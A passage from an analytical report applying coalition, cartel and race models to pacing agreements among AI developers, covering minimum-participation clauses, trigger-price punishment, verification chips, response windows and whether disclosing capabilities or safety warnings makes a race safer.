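Ten farsighted parties can therefore sustain a pact of three, six or nine. No party has to act against its own interest to carry out a threat, because each later exit benefits the party that leaves. But the theory doesn't determine which size they reach. Parties that start with a pact of three may stay there, since a single outsider gains nothing by joining, even though three outsiders joining together would each raise their payoff from 6 to 7.

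A charge for leaving would also help, and Grabisch and colleagues find that such a charge can enlarge the stable coalition. If everyone else keeps to the agreement, a party that leaves saves 5 and loses 2, so any charge above 3 would keep it in. Without an enforcer, the parties would probably have to pay the charge in advance, as a deposit held by a third party.

### Agreements that start only when enough parties join

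A minimum-participation clause writes the dissolution threat into an agreement's terms by letting the agreement take effect only once a set number of parties have signed. Suppose the clause requires all ten. If the other nine have signed, a party gets 15 by signing and 0 by refusing. If fewer have signed, the agreement does not take effect and the party loses nothing by signing. Signing is never the worse choice, so a party can sign without trusting the others. At this stage it need not fear being the only one to hold back, a fear that can break a two-party pact.

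A lower threshold works less smoothly. If the clause requires seven members, each member gets 9 and each outsider gets 14. No member leaves, because the agreement would lapse, and no outsider joins. But every party would rather be one of the three outsiders, and they may spend a long time arguing over which three stay out.

The clause also has the same weakness as the threat to dissolve. If nine parties have signed and the tenth refuses, the signatories would each get 13 instead of nothing by lowering the threshold to nine. A party that foresees this can refuse to sign, wait for the amendment and collect 18, so the clause has to be hard to amend. It must also apply after the agreement has started, or a party can sign, let the agreement take effect and then leave.

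Conditional pledges serve a similar purpose without a common treaty text. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver who will let another driver into the lane only if that driver commits to moving on. Some AI developers have made conditional pledges, which a later section describes.

Suppose there are five developers, with a cost of 5 and a benefit of 2. A, B and C each pledge to limit their pace if at least two others do. D and E each pledge to do so only if all four others do. If all five comply, each gets 5. If D backs out, E stops too because its condition fails, but A, B and C continue because each still has two others complying. D then gets 6 instead of 5, so it has a reason to back out.

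The outcome changes if C also makes its pledge depend on all four others. D's exit then stops C and E at once. That leaves A and B with only each other, so they stop too, and D gets 0. By the rule above, an exit has to stop at least three developers, and under the first set of pledges D's exit stopped only two.

If each developer restrains itself only while all the others comply perfectly, one breach, or one false suspicion of a breach, ends everyone's restraint. The developers could also all keep their pledges without any of them ever showing restraint, because nobody's condition would be met. They still need something that makes them start together, such as a common starting date.

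### Learning how great the danger is

The benefit of restraint depends on how dangerous the unrestrained activity is, which the parties may not know. Kolstad and Ulph assume the danger is the same for everyone and compare what happens when the parties learn it before they sign, after they sign but before they act, or only after they act.

Suppose there are ten parties, restraint costs 5, and its benefit to each party is equally likely to be 0.6 or 3.4, an average of 2.

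| When the parties learn the benefit | Stable membership | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|
| After acting | 3 | 45 |
| Before signing | 9 if it is low, 2 if it is high | 33.5 |
| After signing, before acting | 2 | 29 |

Knowing early how much restraint is worth raises the average membership from 3 to 5.5 but lowers the total gain. Nine parties join when restraint is worth little, and only two when it is worth a lot. A single decision-maker could ignore this knowledge and so could never lose from it, but a group can lose because each member uses it to decide whether the others can manage without that member.

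Learning between signing and acting usually gives the worst result. Nine signatories would all restrain themselves whatever they learned, but if one left, the other eight would still restrain themselves when the benefit turned out to be high, which makes leaving too attractive. A pact of nine is also stable, but only if the low benefit is at least 80 percent likely. In that range, this kind of learning can give the best result of the three. In an early draft of work published in 2007, Kolstad likewise found that uncertainty by itself shrinks an agreement, while learning can shrink or enlarge it.

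These results assume that the parties care only about average payoffs; strong risk aversion can reverse the ranking. They also assume that even the high benefit is below the cost. News of a moderately greater danger can shrink a pact, but if the parties learned that the danger was so extreme that restraint was worth more than 5 to each of them, every party would restrain itself without an agreement.

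Uncertainty about who will gain has a different effect. Kolstad and Ulph describe a model by Na and Shin in which three countries know the total gain but not how it will be divided. All three join if they decide before learning the division, but at most two join if they learn it first. Kolstad and Ulph regard the full agreement as an artefact of having only three countries. That is a fair objection for climate policy, but three is a realistic number of leading AI developers. Companies that do not yet know which of them will be ahead may find it easier to agree than they will once they know.

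### From treaties to AI developers

The rule about exits applies well to AI developers. A developer will stay in a pacing agreement if enough others would stop complying once it left, which is much more plausible with four or five members than with a hundred. The finding that large agreements shrink to a few members is therefore a weak reason to expect an agreement among a handful of companies to fail. With *c*/*b* at 2.5, three developers would all stay, and five could too if each cared enough about later periods.

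Findings about outsiders to climate treaties apply only partly to AI agreements. A climate treaty among the largest emitters can leave out many small ones. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* concludes that negotiating with only the twenty or so largest would help, even if the talks broke down into two or three competing treaties. A pact among the leading AI developers could work in the same way as long as the others stayed well behind. But while an outsider in a treaty model only benefits from the members' restraint, an AI company that keeps racing also catches up with the members and may take their customers and staff.

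Suppose each racing outsider lowers every member's payoff by 0.4. With ten developers, a pact of three now gives its members 6 − 5 − 2.8 = −1.8 each, so they abandon it. The smallest pact worth having has four members, who get 0.6 each, and it is stable because it would collapse if any member left. With a hundred developers, the smallest such pact has nineteen members. The number of parties did not affect the size of the stable pact in the treaty model, but it does here, because when more outsiders can catch up, more developers have to sign before restraint is worthwhile for any of them. Nobody has measured the loss each outsider causes for AI companies, and it would depend on how quickly outsiders can close the gap.

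Treaty models also add up the parties' contributions, so that three restrained countries do three times as much good as one. This suits greenhouse gases better than AI if the main danger is that any one developer might build an uncontrollable system. Restraint by nine out of ten developers might then achieve little, and a partial pact would be worth much less than the models imply. But every developer's restraint would be essential, so none would gain by leaving a pact that included them all.

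The greatest difference is in what counts as leaving. Chander and Tulkens distinguish a country that declines to take part from one that signs and then does not comply. The models in this section deal with the first case, in which everyone sees the exit and can respond. In the pact of three, a member that leaves openly gets 0, because the other two stop cooperating. If it stays in name but races in secret, the other two keep cooperating, and it gets 4 rather than the 1 it would get by complying.

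## Secret defection and the time left to respond

A developer that stays in a pact and races in secret gains only while the others keep cooperating. The earlier formula for detection delay assumed that the others would be certain to discover the breach after a known number of periods. Rivals rarely have such clear evidence. A developer that releases a surprisingly strong model may have broken a limit on training, or it may have found a better method while complying. The others have to decide how to respond without knowing which explanation is true.

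### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Price-fixing cartels have the same problem. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to limit their output to keep the price high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not how much the others produce. The price also depends on demand, which no firm observes directly, so a low price may mean that a firm has overproduced or only that demand has fallen.

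The cartel in the model works as follows.

1. The firms agree on a restricted output for each of them, a trigger price and a length of punishment.
2. Each firm produces its restricted output as long as the price stays at or above the trigger.
3. If the price falls below the trigger, every firm switches to the output it would choose if there were no cartel.
4. After the agreed number of periods, whatever has happened to the price in the meantime, they all return to the restricted output.

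A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely. The agreement holds if the extra profit is no greater than the increase in the probability of a price war multiplied by what the war would cost the firm.

In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so every firm can infer that a low price came from weak demand. They still start a price war, because if they ignored low prices, each firm could overproduce without risk and would do so. The punishment is also credible, because each firm's output during the war is its best response to the others' output.

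The two developers from the earlier example can use the same rule. Suppose an outside estimate of training activity raises an alarm with probability *a* when both comply and with probability *b* when one breaks the agreement. After an alarm, both race for *n* periods and then return to the agreement. With the earlier payoffs, the agreement holds if

(*b* − 2*a*)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) ≥ 1.

If the evidence is perfect, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, which gives the earlier condition for a limited punishment. False alarms count twice because they make an alarm weaker evidence of a breach and lower the value of the cooperation that a defector would put at risk.

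Suppose *a* is 10 percent, *b* is 60 percent and the discount factor is 0.9. Four periods of racing are enough to deter a breach, but three are just too few. With four, the developers spend about 29 percent of their time racing, although neither ever breaks the agreement, and they average 2.53 instead of 3. If false alarms become twice as common, each race has to last eight periods, and the developers race 62 percent of the time and average 1.99. Unless a breach more than doubles the chance of an alarm, no length of punishment can deter it, however patient the developers are.

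Green and Porter thought the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s fitted their model well. Using figures close to Porter's estimates for it, they calculated that a price war would break out about once a year and last ten weeks. In the model, these price wars help hold the cartel together, though observers had usually taken them as a sign that a cartel was failing.

The cartel model fits AI imperfectly because it assumes a stable industry and firms that cannot single out a suspected cheat for punishment. Railroads could also restore their old prices after a price war, whereas developers that have raced for four periods keep the stronger models they built, along with any danger those models bring. A false alarm therefore does more harm in a pacing agreement than in a cartel.

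As a remedy, developers could choose a looser limit on their pace, which would need less punishment to enforce. Green and Porter note that Porter had shown that a cartel of this kind similarly does best to give up some profit in normal times so that price wars can be rarer and shorter.

### Why cartel members reported their own sales

Better evidence would also reduce the need for punishment. The parties' own reports are the easiest evidence to get, but a party that has cheated has a reason to lie. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) studies cartels that relied on such reports anyway.

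The five major producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, ran a global cartel from the early 1990s until mid-1995. Each had a sales quota and reported its sales to an executive at one of the members, Ajinomoto, who prepared monthly scorecards for the group. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less than theirs. Five citric acid producers used a similar system and had Swiss auditors check the reports. Decades earlier, under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country paid 4 dollars for each ton above its quota and received 2 dollars for each ton below it.

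Some members of the lysine cartel lied. Ajinomoto, whose global quota for 1992 was 73,500 tons, hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors. The agreement was still largely successful. Harrington and Skrzypacz explain how honest reporting can be in a firm's interest even when nobody can check the reports.

In their model, a firm pays the others a fixed sum for each unit it reports selling. The payment acts like a higher production cost, so the firm gains nothing by undercutting the agreed price, but it also gives the firm a reason to underreport. The cartel counters this by making its own collapse more likely when total reported sales are low. A firm that hides a unit saves one payment but puts all its future cartel profits at slightly greater risk. Overreporting also puts the cartel at risk, because it could push the reported total above what the market could have bought.

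The method works only if total demand is predictable enough. In a simple version where every level of demand between a minimum and a maximum is equally likely, the maximum must be less than three times the minimum with three firms, less than twice with four, and less than about 1.7 times with five. As in the trigger-price model, some risk of collapse has to remain even when everyone is honest.

Enforcement would be much easier if the firms knew total demand exactly, because their reports would not add up to it if one were false. This favors agreements that limit computing power. If chip makers disclosed how many advanced chips they had sold, the developers' reports would have to add up to a known number. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes an international registry of chips and chip factories, but it warns that a government could claim that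 some of its chips had gone missing, and even a complete count would not show what the chips were computing.

### How long cartels lasted

Self-policing agreements can survive for years. The review *What determines cartel success?* found an average duration of about five years across a range of studies, but durations clustered into short and long, so few cartels lasted close to the average. Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency* reports an average of eight years for a sample of international cartels from the 1990s. Both figures depend on which cartels left records, and undiscovered cartels may have lasted longer or shorter.

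The same sample comes from *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011), which distinguishes cartels that antitrust authorities broke up from those that ended through defection, disagreement or the entry of new competitors. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheating were significantly more likely to be in the second group, and Levenstein and Suslow conclude that cartels that have to punish are not stable.

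This finding fits poorly with the trigger-price model, in which occasional punishment is a sign of a working agreement. It does not refute the model, since cartels that were already failing may have had more cheating to punish. But it suggests that a pacing agreement with frequent retaliation would be at risk of failing, even if it could in theory recover each time.

The records give more support to the idea that impatience breaks agreements. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* found that changes in individual firms' discount rates had a significant effect on how long a cartel lasted, while market interest rates had little effect. Levenstein and Suslow did find a link to interest rates in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, which examined more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. Those cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high. A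 developer that is running out of money may therefore be more likely to defect than a well-funded rival that signed the same terms.

### When inspection is itself a threat

More information can make an agreement less safe. Some cartels have deliberately kept members' sales private. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2017) shows that this can raise profits when each firm is supposed to stay in its home market. A firm that knows exactly what a rival charges and sells can plan a more profitable way to take that rival's customers.

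The problem is worse between military rivals. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the transparency needed to assure compliance can threaten the security of the country that provides it. For example, an inspector who counts a country's missiles may also learn where they are, which would help a rival target them. A country may therefore refuse inspection even if it intends to comply, and its rival will not sign without inspection.

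Inspections can expose enough secrets to rule out an agreement that both sides want. Suppose a developer gets 3 by complying, 5 from a secret breach that inspectors miss, and 1 from a breach that they catch. Racing without an agreement also gives 1. Inspectors then need at least a 50 percent chance of catching a breach to deter it. Suppose the access they need also exposes some of the developer's secrets, which lowers its payoff by 3 multiplied by that chance. At 50 percent, complying is worth 1.5, which still beats racing. Above 67 percent, complying is worth less than racing. If the multiplier were 5, complying would be worth only 0.5 at the lowest level of access that deters a breach, so no inspection scheme could work.

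AI developers have secrets of this kind. An inspector who checks that a training run stays within a limit may see the methods that make the run efficient. Evaluators who work inside a company, discussed in a later section, would have similar access.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a proposed technology that would let a developer prove it had respected a limit without revealing everything else its chips had done. An extra processor attached to an AI chip would allow others to verify claims about the chip's activity. The technology would work only if rivals trusted it, so *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that they design parts of it together, watch its production and test samples of the finished devices. If inspectors examined a random one in every thousand devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching an attempt to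 slip in 1,000 compromised ones.

### How long a leader has to respond

Accurate evidence is of little use if it arrives too late. The response window is the time a party has to respond to a secret defection before the defector's lead becomes decisive. In 1989, US officials assessing how to verify START, a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union, treated timely countermeasures as a requirement separate from collecting information and judging its significance.

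*Agreements Have a Clock*, published in November 2026, calculates the time left to respond for two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. They agree to pause capability research for 36 months while their safety research continues. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and restart its own capability research before the follower catches up.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it learns from what the leader has already done. Suppose that it covers a distance *a* each month by its own research, and that diffusion closes a share *f* of the remaining gap *G*. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the follower catches a halted leader after

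*T* = ln(1 + *fG*/*a*)/*f* months.

For example, suppose that each month diffusion closes 13.2 percent of the remaining gap and the follower's own research closes 3.4 percent of the original gap. At its initial speed, the follower would catch up in six months. It actually needs twelve, because it has less left to learn from the leader as the gap narrows.

The twelve months shrink during the pause even if both countries comply. The gap in capability stays the same, but the countries keep installing chips, so a secret program that starts later covers the gap faster. In the full model, computing power doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every year because extra computing power has diminishing returns. After 24 months of compliance, the follower would need only 5.74 months to cover the gap.

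### When monitoring becomes too expensive

A shorter window makes deterrence harder. In the paper's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if they race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival does not find out in time. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts, and the defector gets 1. A country that keeps waiting while the other advances gets 0.6, so restarting is the better reply and the threat to restart is believable.

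The agreement has to meet two conditions.

1. Monitoring must deter a breach. If *q* is the chance of timely detection, a defector expects 3.2 − 2.2*q*. Complying is at least as good if *q* is 32 percent or more.
2. Both countries must be willing to pay for the monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from the agreement, and monitoring costs each of them 27 multiplied by the average number of findings per month that it would produce during a breach. They will therefore pay for at most 0.0556 findings a month, or one every 18 months.

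At that maximum rate, monitoring takes 6.89 months to reach a 32 percent chance of detection. If the time left to respond is shorter than this critical window, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
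| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. By month 24, monitoring could still deter a breach, but each country would be left with 0.70, less than the 1 it could get by racing.

A 32 percent chance of detection deters defection but does not prevent it, and a country that does defect succeeds 68 percent of the time. The agreement holds because defecting is not worth the risk on average, so a government that misjudges the odds or enjoys risk might still defect.

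### What moves the date

The date of 18.9 months is illustrative because it depends on assumed values for the national payoffs, the monitoring cost, the growth of computing power and the leader's own window, which is fixed at 12 months. The six-month lag and the initial 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, and together they determine the model's diffusion rate. The following table shows how the last date at which cooperation is possible depends on these choices.

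| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's window also shrinks from 12 months | 12.4 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
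| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

In the example, matched safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe under mutual restraint from 10 to 6.8 percent. This makes the agreement worth more to both countries and reduces the critical window to 5.44 months. Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the window to 3.45 months. In that case the agreement can last until month 31.8, after which a secret program could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart.

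The pause would also last longer if the countries stopped adding chips. In this model, a pact that froze both countries' computing power from the start would keep the follower's catch-up time at 12 months. Halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen the initial catch-up time to 14.9 months, while inspections that leaked the leader's methods would shorten it. The paper counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman describe, so its dates may be too optimistic.

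The danger of a race also affects when cooperation is possible. The example assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the paper's simulation of the scenario gives 80 percent. At that level, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart is not believable and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation is possible until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is only 28 percent, the threat works from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

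Catching up may also be the wrong test of a decisive lead. In the model, a follower that breaks the pause at the start and overtakes the waiting leader still loses the race to the most advanced systems, because the leader restarts on schedule and progresses much faster. The follower therefore benefits from the breach only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it before the leader recovers.

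Rival companies may be more evenly matched than these two countries. Between equals, a secret advance puts the defector ahead at once, so how long an agreement can last depends on how large a lead is needed to decide the contest. If the lead must equal the progress a developer would make in the first twelve months at full speed, an agreement can last until month 12.4. If six months' progress is enough, the agreement cannot start at the assumed monitoring cost. Evenly matched companies therefore need cheaper or faster monitoring than the leader and follower in the main example.

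### Easy to break, quick to answer

If response time matters this much, making an agreement hard to break may not be the best way to protect it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares two pacts that would use the same kind of chip. Under a verification pact, the chips provide proof of what computations they have run, and each side can still break the rules and face the other's response. Under a ruleset pact, the chips block forbidden computations, and all or most participants must consent to any change in the rules.

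The comparison rests on a simple condition. Give the agreement a value of 1, and let winning the race be worth *W*. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability *c*, and the first side to defect wins an otherwise safe race with probability *p*, neither side gains by defecting as long as

*W*(1 − *c*)*p* < 1.

With *W* at 1.5 and *c* at 10 percent, the agreement is stable if *p* is below 74 percent. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 percent. The limit also falls if losing to a rival is better than catastrophe, which the paper acknowledges is likely. If losing were worth 0.3, for example, the 74 percent limit would fall to 68 percent.

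A verification pact keeps *p* close to one half, because the other side can abandon the limits as soon as it detects a breach. At 50 percent, defection is worth about 0.68 in the first case, well below the value of 1 for staying. A ruleset pact is harder to break, but a state that found a flaw in the chips could unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed locked. If this raised its chance of winning to 90 percent, defection would be worth about 1.2. The defector could also keep its rival bound for longer by refusing to approve any change to the rules.

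Under a verification pact, both sides keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, so the end of the agreement could start a sudden and very dangerous race. Up to a point, this danger helps deterrence, since a higher *c* makes defection less attractive, but it also makes any failure of the agreement worse.

A quick response does not help if a breach can succeed before the response arrives. A ruleset pact would then be safer, because it blocks the breach instead of relying on a response. In April 2025, the paper considered such a fast breach unlikely, since near-real-time verification would leave a defector perhaps only hours to act. But the growth in computing power that shortens the follower's catch-up time would also shorten the time a breach needs to become decisive. A pact that starts with chips that report violations may therefore later need chips that prevent them.

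## Whether sharing information makes a race safer

Inspections and reporting chips would show what a developer is doing. Developers could also reveal what they privately know, such as how strong an unreleased model is or what dangers their tests have found. This differs from cheap talk, which nobody can check, because the information is true, and from the pooling of knowledge inside a defecting group because rivals receive it. An early formal model of an AI race suggests that such openness can intensify the race, although it might also calm a developer that overestimates its rivals and may be hurrying for no reason.

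### What each team knows about the others

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

- Each team has a capability *x*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 to 1. Its score is *x* − *s*, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
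- A disaster gives every team 0. If the system works, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Full safety costs one point of score, so when μ is large, skill usually decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

Suppose neither of two teams knows any capability, including its own. Both choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins half the time. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The two effects balance when *se*/μ = 1/2, so each team chooses *s* = μ/(2*e*), up to the maximum of 1.

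If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team wins, and a strong team has less need to take risks. The equilibrium safety level is *x*/(1 + *e*), again capped at 1.

If both teams' capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between them matters. When enmity *e* is 1, the weaker team gets nothing by losing, so it would give up all its safety if that could win the race. The leader stays ahead only if it keeps its safety at Δ or below. With lower enmity, the weaker team has something to lose from a disaster, so the leader can raise its safety to Δ/*e*.

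For small μ, the probability of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities, is 1 − μ/(2*e*) when no team knows any capability, even its own, 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + *e*)) when each team knows only its own, and 1 − μ/(3*e*) when all capabilities are public. The table includes larger values of μ, for which some teams reach full safety.

| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
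|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Making capabilities public can raise or lower the risk of disaster. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 4, two teams with capabilities of 3.2 and 3.0 both choose full safety if each knows only its own capability. If they learn how close they are, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. With capabilities of 1.0 and 0.2, public information makes the race safer, because the leader raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.8 once it sees how far ahead it is. But a winner that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, which means the other team is weak too. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the top two teams are close, even if both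 are strong. Public information increases the risk more when there are more teams. With full enmity and μ = 10, it raises the risk from 1.3 to 9.7 percent with two teams, and from 0.5 to 22 percent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. Their formulas only partly support this, because when enmity is lower and μ is small, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Complete ignorance is always the safest condition, but companies that regularly test strong models are largely no longer ignorant.

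The model contains no agreement, but it can be used to estimate how making capabilities public could affect one. Suppose two developers with *e* = 1 and μ = 4 agree on full safety. Before either knows any capability, secretly cutting safety by a small amount ε adds ε/4 to a developer's chance of winning and ε/2 to its chance of causing a disaster, so the agreement is self-enforcing. Once capabilities are public and differ by Δ, the weaker developer expects 0 from complying and 1 − Δ from cutting its safety just enough to overtake. It gains by defecting whenever Δ is below 1, which happens 44 percent of the time. If the stronger developer kept to the agreement, such defections would cause a disaster in 21 percent of races. If each developer knew only its own capability, at least one would be tempted to defect just as often, but the risk of disaster would be about 1 percent because only weak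 developers would defect and they would seldom win.

### When luck can decide the race

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their version, which describes two states, a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*md*)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6 and 98 percent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

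Ignorance of all capabilities is still at least as safe as private knowledge. Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge now depends on *m*. In the main numerical example, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below 6 and riskier when it is above 6. The earlier warning that public knowledge adds risk therefore still applies to decisive races between hostile rivals, but the opposite holds when luck matters more.

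Rivals that know they are equally capable cut safety because a tiny lead might win. If luck often overturns a tiny lead, cutting safety helps little, and both soon become more careful. States that know only their own capability respond less to a fall in *m*, because the weak ones keep cutting safety to try to beat rivals that may be too far ahead to catch. If capabilities were public, weak states would know when they were too far behind and would stop taking that risk.

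Publicity may also do little harm in a decisive race. With the same μ and enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49.5 percent in the fully decisive case under both private and public knowledge.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the buildup. But disclosure would have shown that both countries had few missiles, and the paper's model predicts that rivals race hard when they know they are close. The paper's example is the space race, which the United States joined in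 earnest after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik.

They recommend openness early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which research will succeed, and more secrecy near the end. In the model, decisiveness (*m*) is fixed and both sides know it, whereas AI developers have to guess it. A developer that expects automated research to turn a small lead into a large one will behave as if *m* were high, even if that expectation is wrong.

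Learning who is ahead could also make a developer regret an earlier promise. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, test this for a pledge to donate part of any extremely large profit from AI. The pledge shrinks the gap between winning and losing, so it works like a reduction in enmity. Suppose that *e* and μ are both 1, firms pledge half the prize, and they value donated money 60 percent as much as money they keep. The pledge then lowers effective enmity to 0.625 and the risk under public knowledge from 67 to 49 percent. Once the firms know their capabilities, the leader would want to cancel the pledge for both only if its lead were above 0.8, which happens 4 percent of the time. The weaker firm would never want to cancel it. More generally, the paper finds that firms rarely wish to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. The analysis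 assumes that the winner honours the pledge, although Bova and colleagues note that a company with such profits might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings.

### Warnings that carry news of progress

A developer that discovers a danger may want to warn others without revealing how advanced its research is, but this is hard to do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement alerted the software's maintainers that they had to repair it, but also showed competitors that a model with this ability was feasible.

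*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this episode to introduce a model of such warnings. Ding acknowledges that public records do not establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI did report that it began a concentrated effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

In Ding's model, a laboratory has proof that its system is dangerous and knows whether its research has reached an advanced stage. A warning proves the danger but not the stage. Tests find dangers more often in advanced projects, however, so a rival treats the warning as evidence of progress and either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up. Proof of danger discourages the rival from speeding up, but facing a more advanced competitor gives it a reason to do so, as long as it can still catch up.

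In the numerical example, 70 percent of laboratories with dangerous findings are advanced, and the rival gains by speeding up if it thinks the chance that the laboratory is advanced is above 60 percent. A laboratory that gives a warning gains *b*, which is 4 here and includes the lower risk of a shared accident and any outside reward. Reporting also sets it back by an amount that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1.

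1. If the rival never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often. Seventy percent of warnings would come from advanced ones, so the rival would do better to speed up.
2. If the rival always sped up, advanced laboratories would warn only when reporting cost them less than 1, and the others when it cost less than 3. Only 44 percent of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, so the rival would do better to keep its pace.
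3. In equilibrium the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. Advanced laboratories report 18 percent of their dangerous findings and the others report 28 percent. The chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory is then exactly 60 percent, which leaves the rival indifferent.

As the reward for warning, *b*, rises, laboratories warn more often, but the rival also speeds up after a larger share of warnings. Someone who looked only at the published warnings would miss this, because the share of warnings from advanced laboratories stays at 60 percent until the rival speeds up after every warning.

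| Benefit to the laboratory from warning | Rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 11% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 (the safest reward) | 38% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 100% | +0.077 |

In this model, voluntary warnings always lower the accident risk if the laboratory gets no outside reward for giving them. The laboratory shares in the harm from an accident, so it warns only if the repairs prevent more harm than the rival's extra speed causes. This no longer holds if the extra speed mainly endangers people whose losses the laboratory does not bear.

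Adding a confidential channel to those who can repair the problem works much better than public warnings alone. Suppose *b* is 4 and the rival cannot see this channel, which reaches fewer defenders than a public warning does. Some advanced laboratories use it, and the rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings. The reduction in accident probability grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points.

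### When nobody speaks

Complete silence is also an equilibrium in Ding's example if *b* is at most 1, which holds when there is no outside reward. The rival expects no warning and would take any warning as a sign that the laboratory is advanced. It would then certainly speed up, so no laboratory gains by giving a warning.

Ding argues that this silence is fragile. A less advanced laboratory loses less than an advanced one when its rival speeds up, so it would gain from warning under a wider range of responses. The rival should therefore attribute an unexpected warning to a less advanced laboratory and keep its current pace. Laboratories that foresee this will start to warn. The result depends on what the rival infers from an unexpected warning, just as the result of an unexpected proposal to defect depends on what the other party infers from it.

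A developer may also keep a success secret in the hope that its rival will give up. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, study two firms that do not know whether the first stage of a project is possible. Disclosing a solution earns a reward but lets the rival start on the second stage. A firm that succeeds early discloses its solution, but one that succeeds later keeps quiet because its rival, having seen no success for a long time, may soon decide that the first stage is impossible and quit. This motive for secrecy is weak among leading AI developers, which show little sign of leaving the race.

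Staying silent may also fail to protect a party's secret, because others draw conclusions from the silence. Economists call this argument unravelling, and DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, trace it to work by Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman in 1981.

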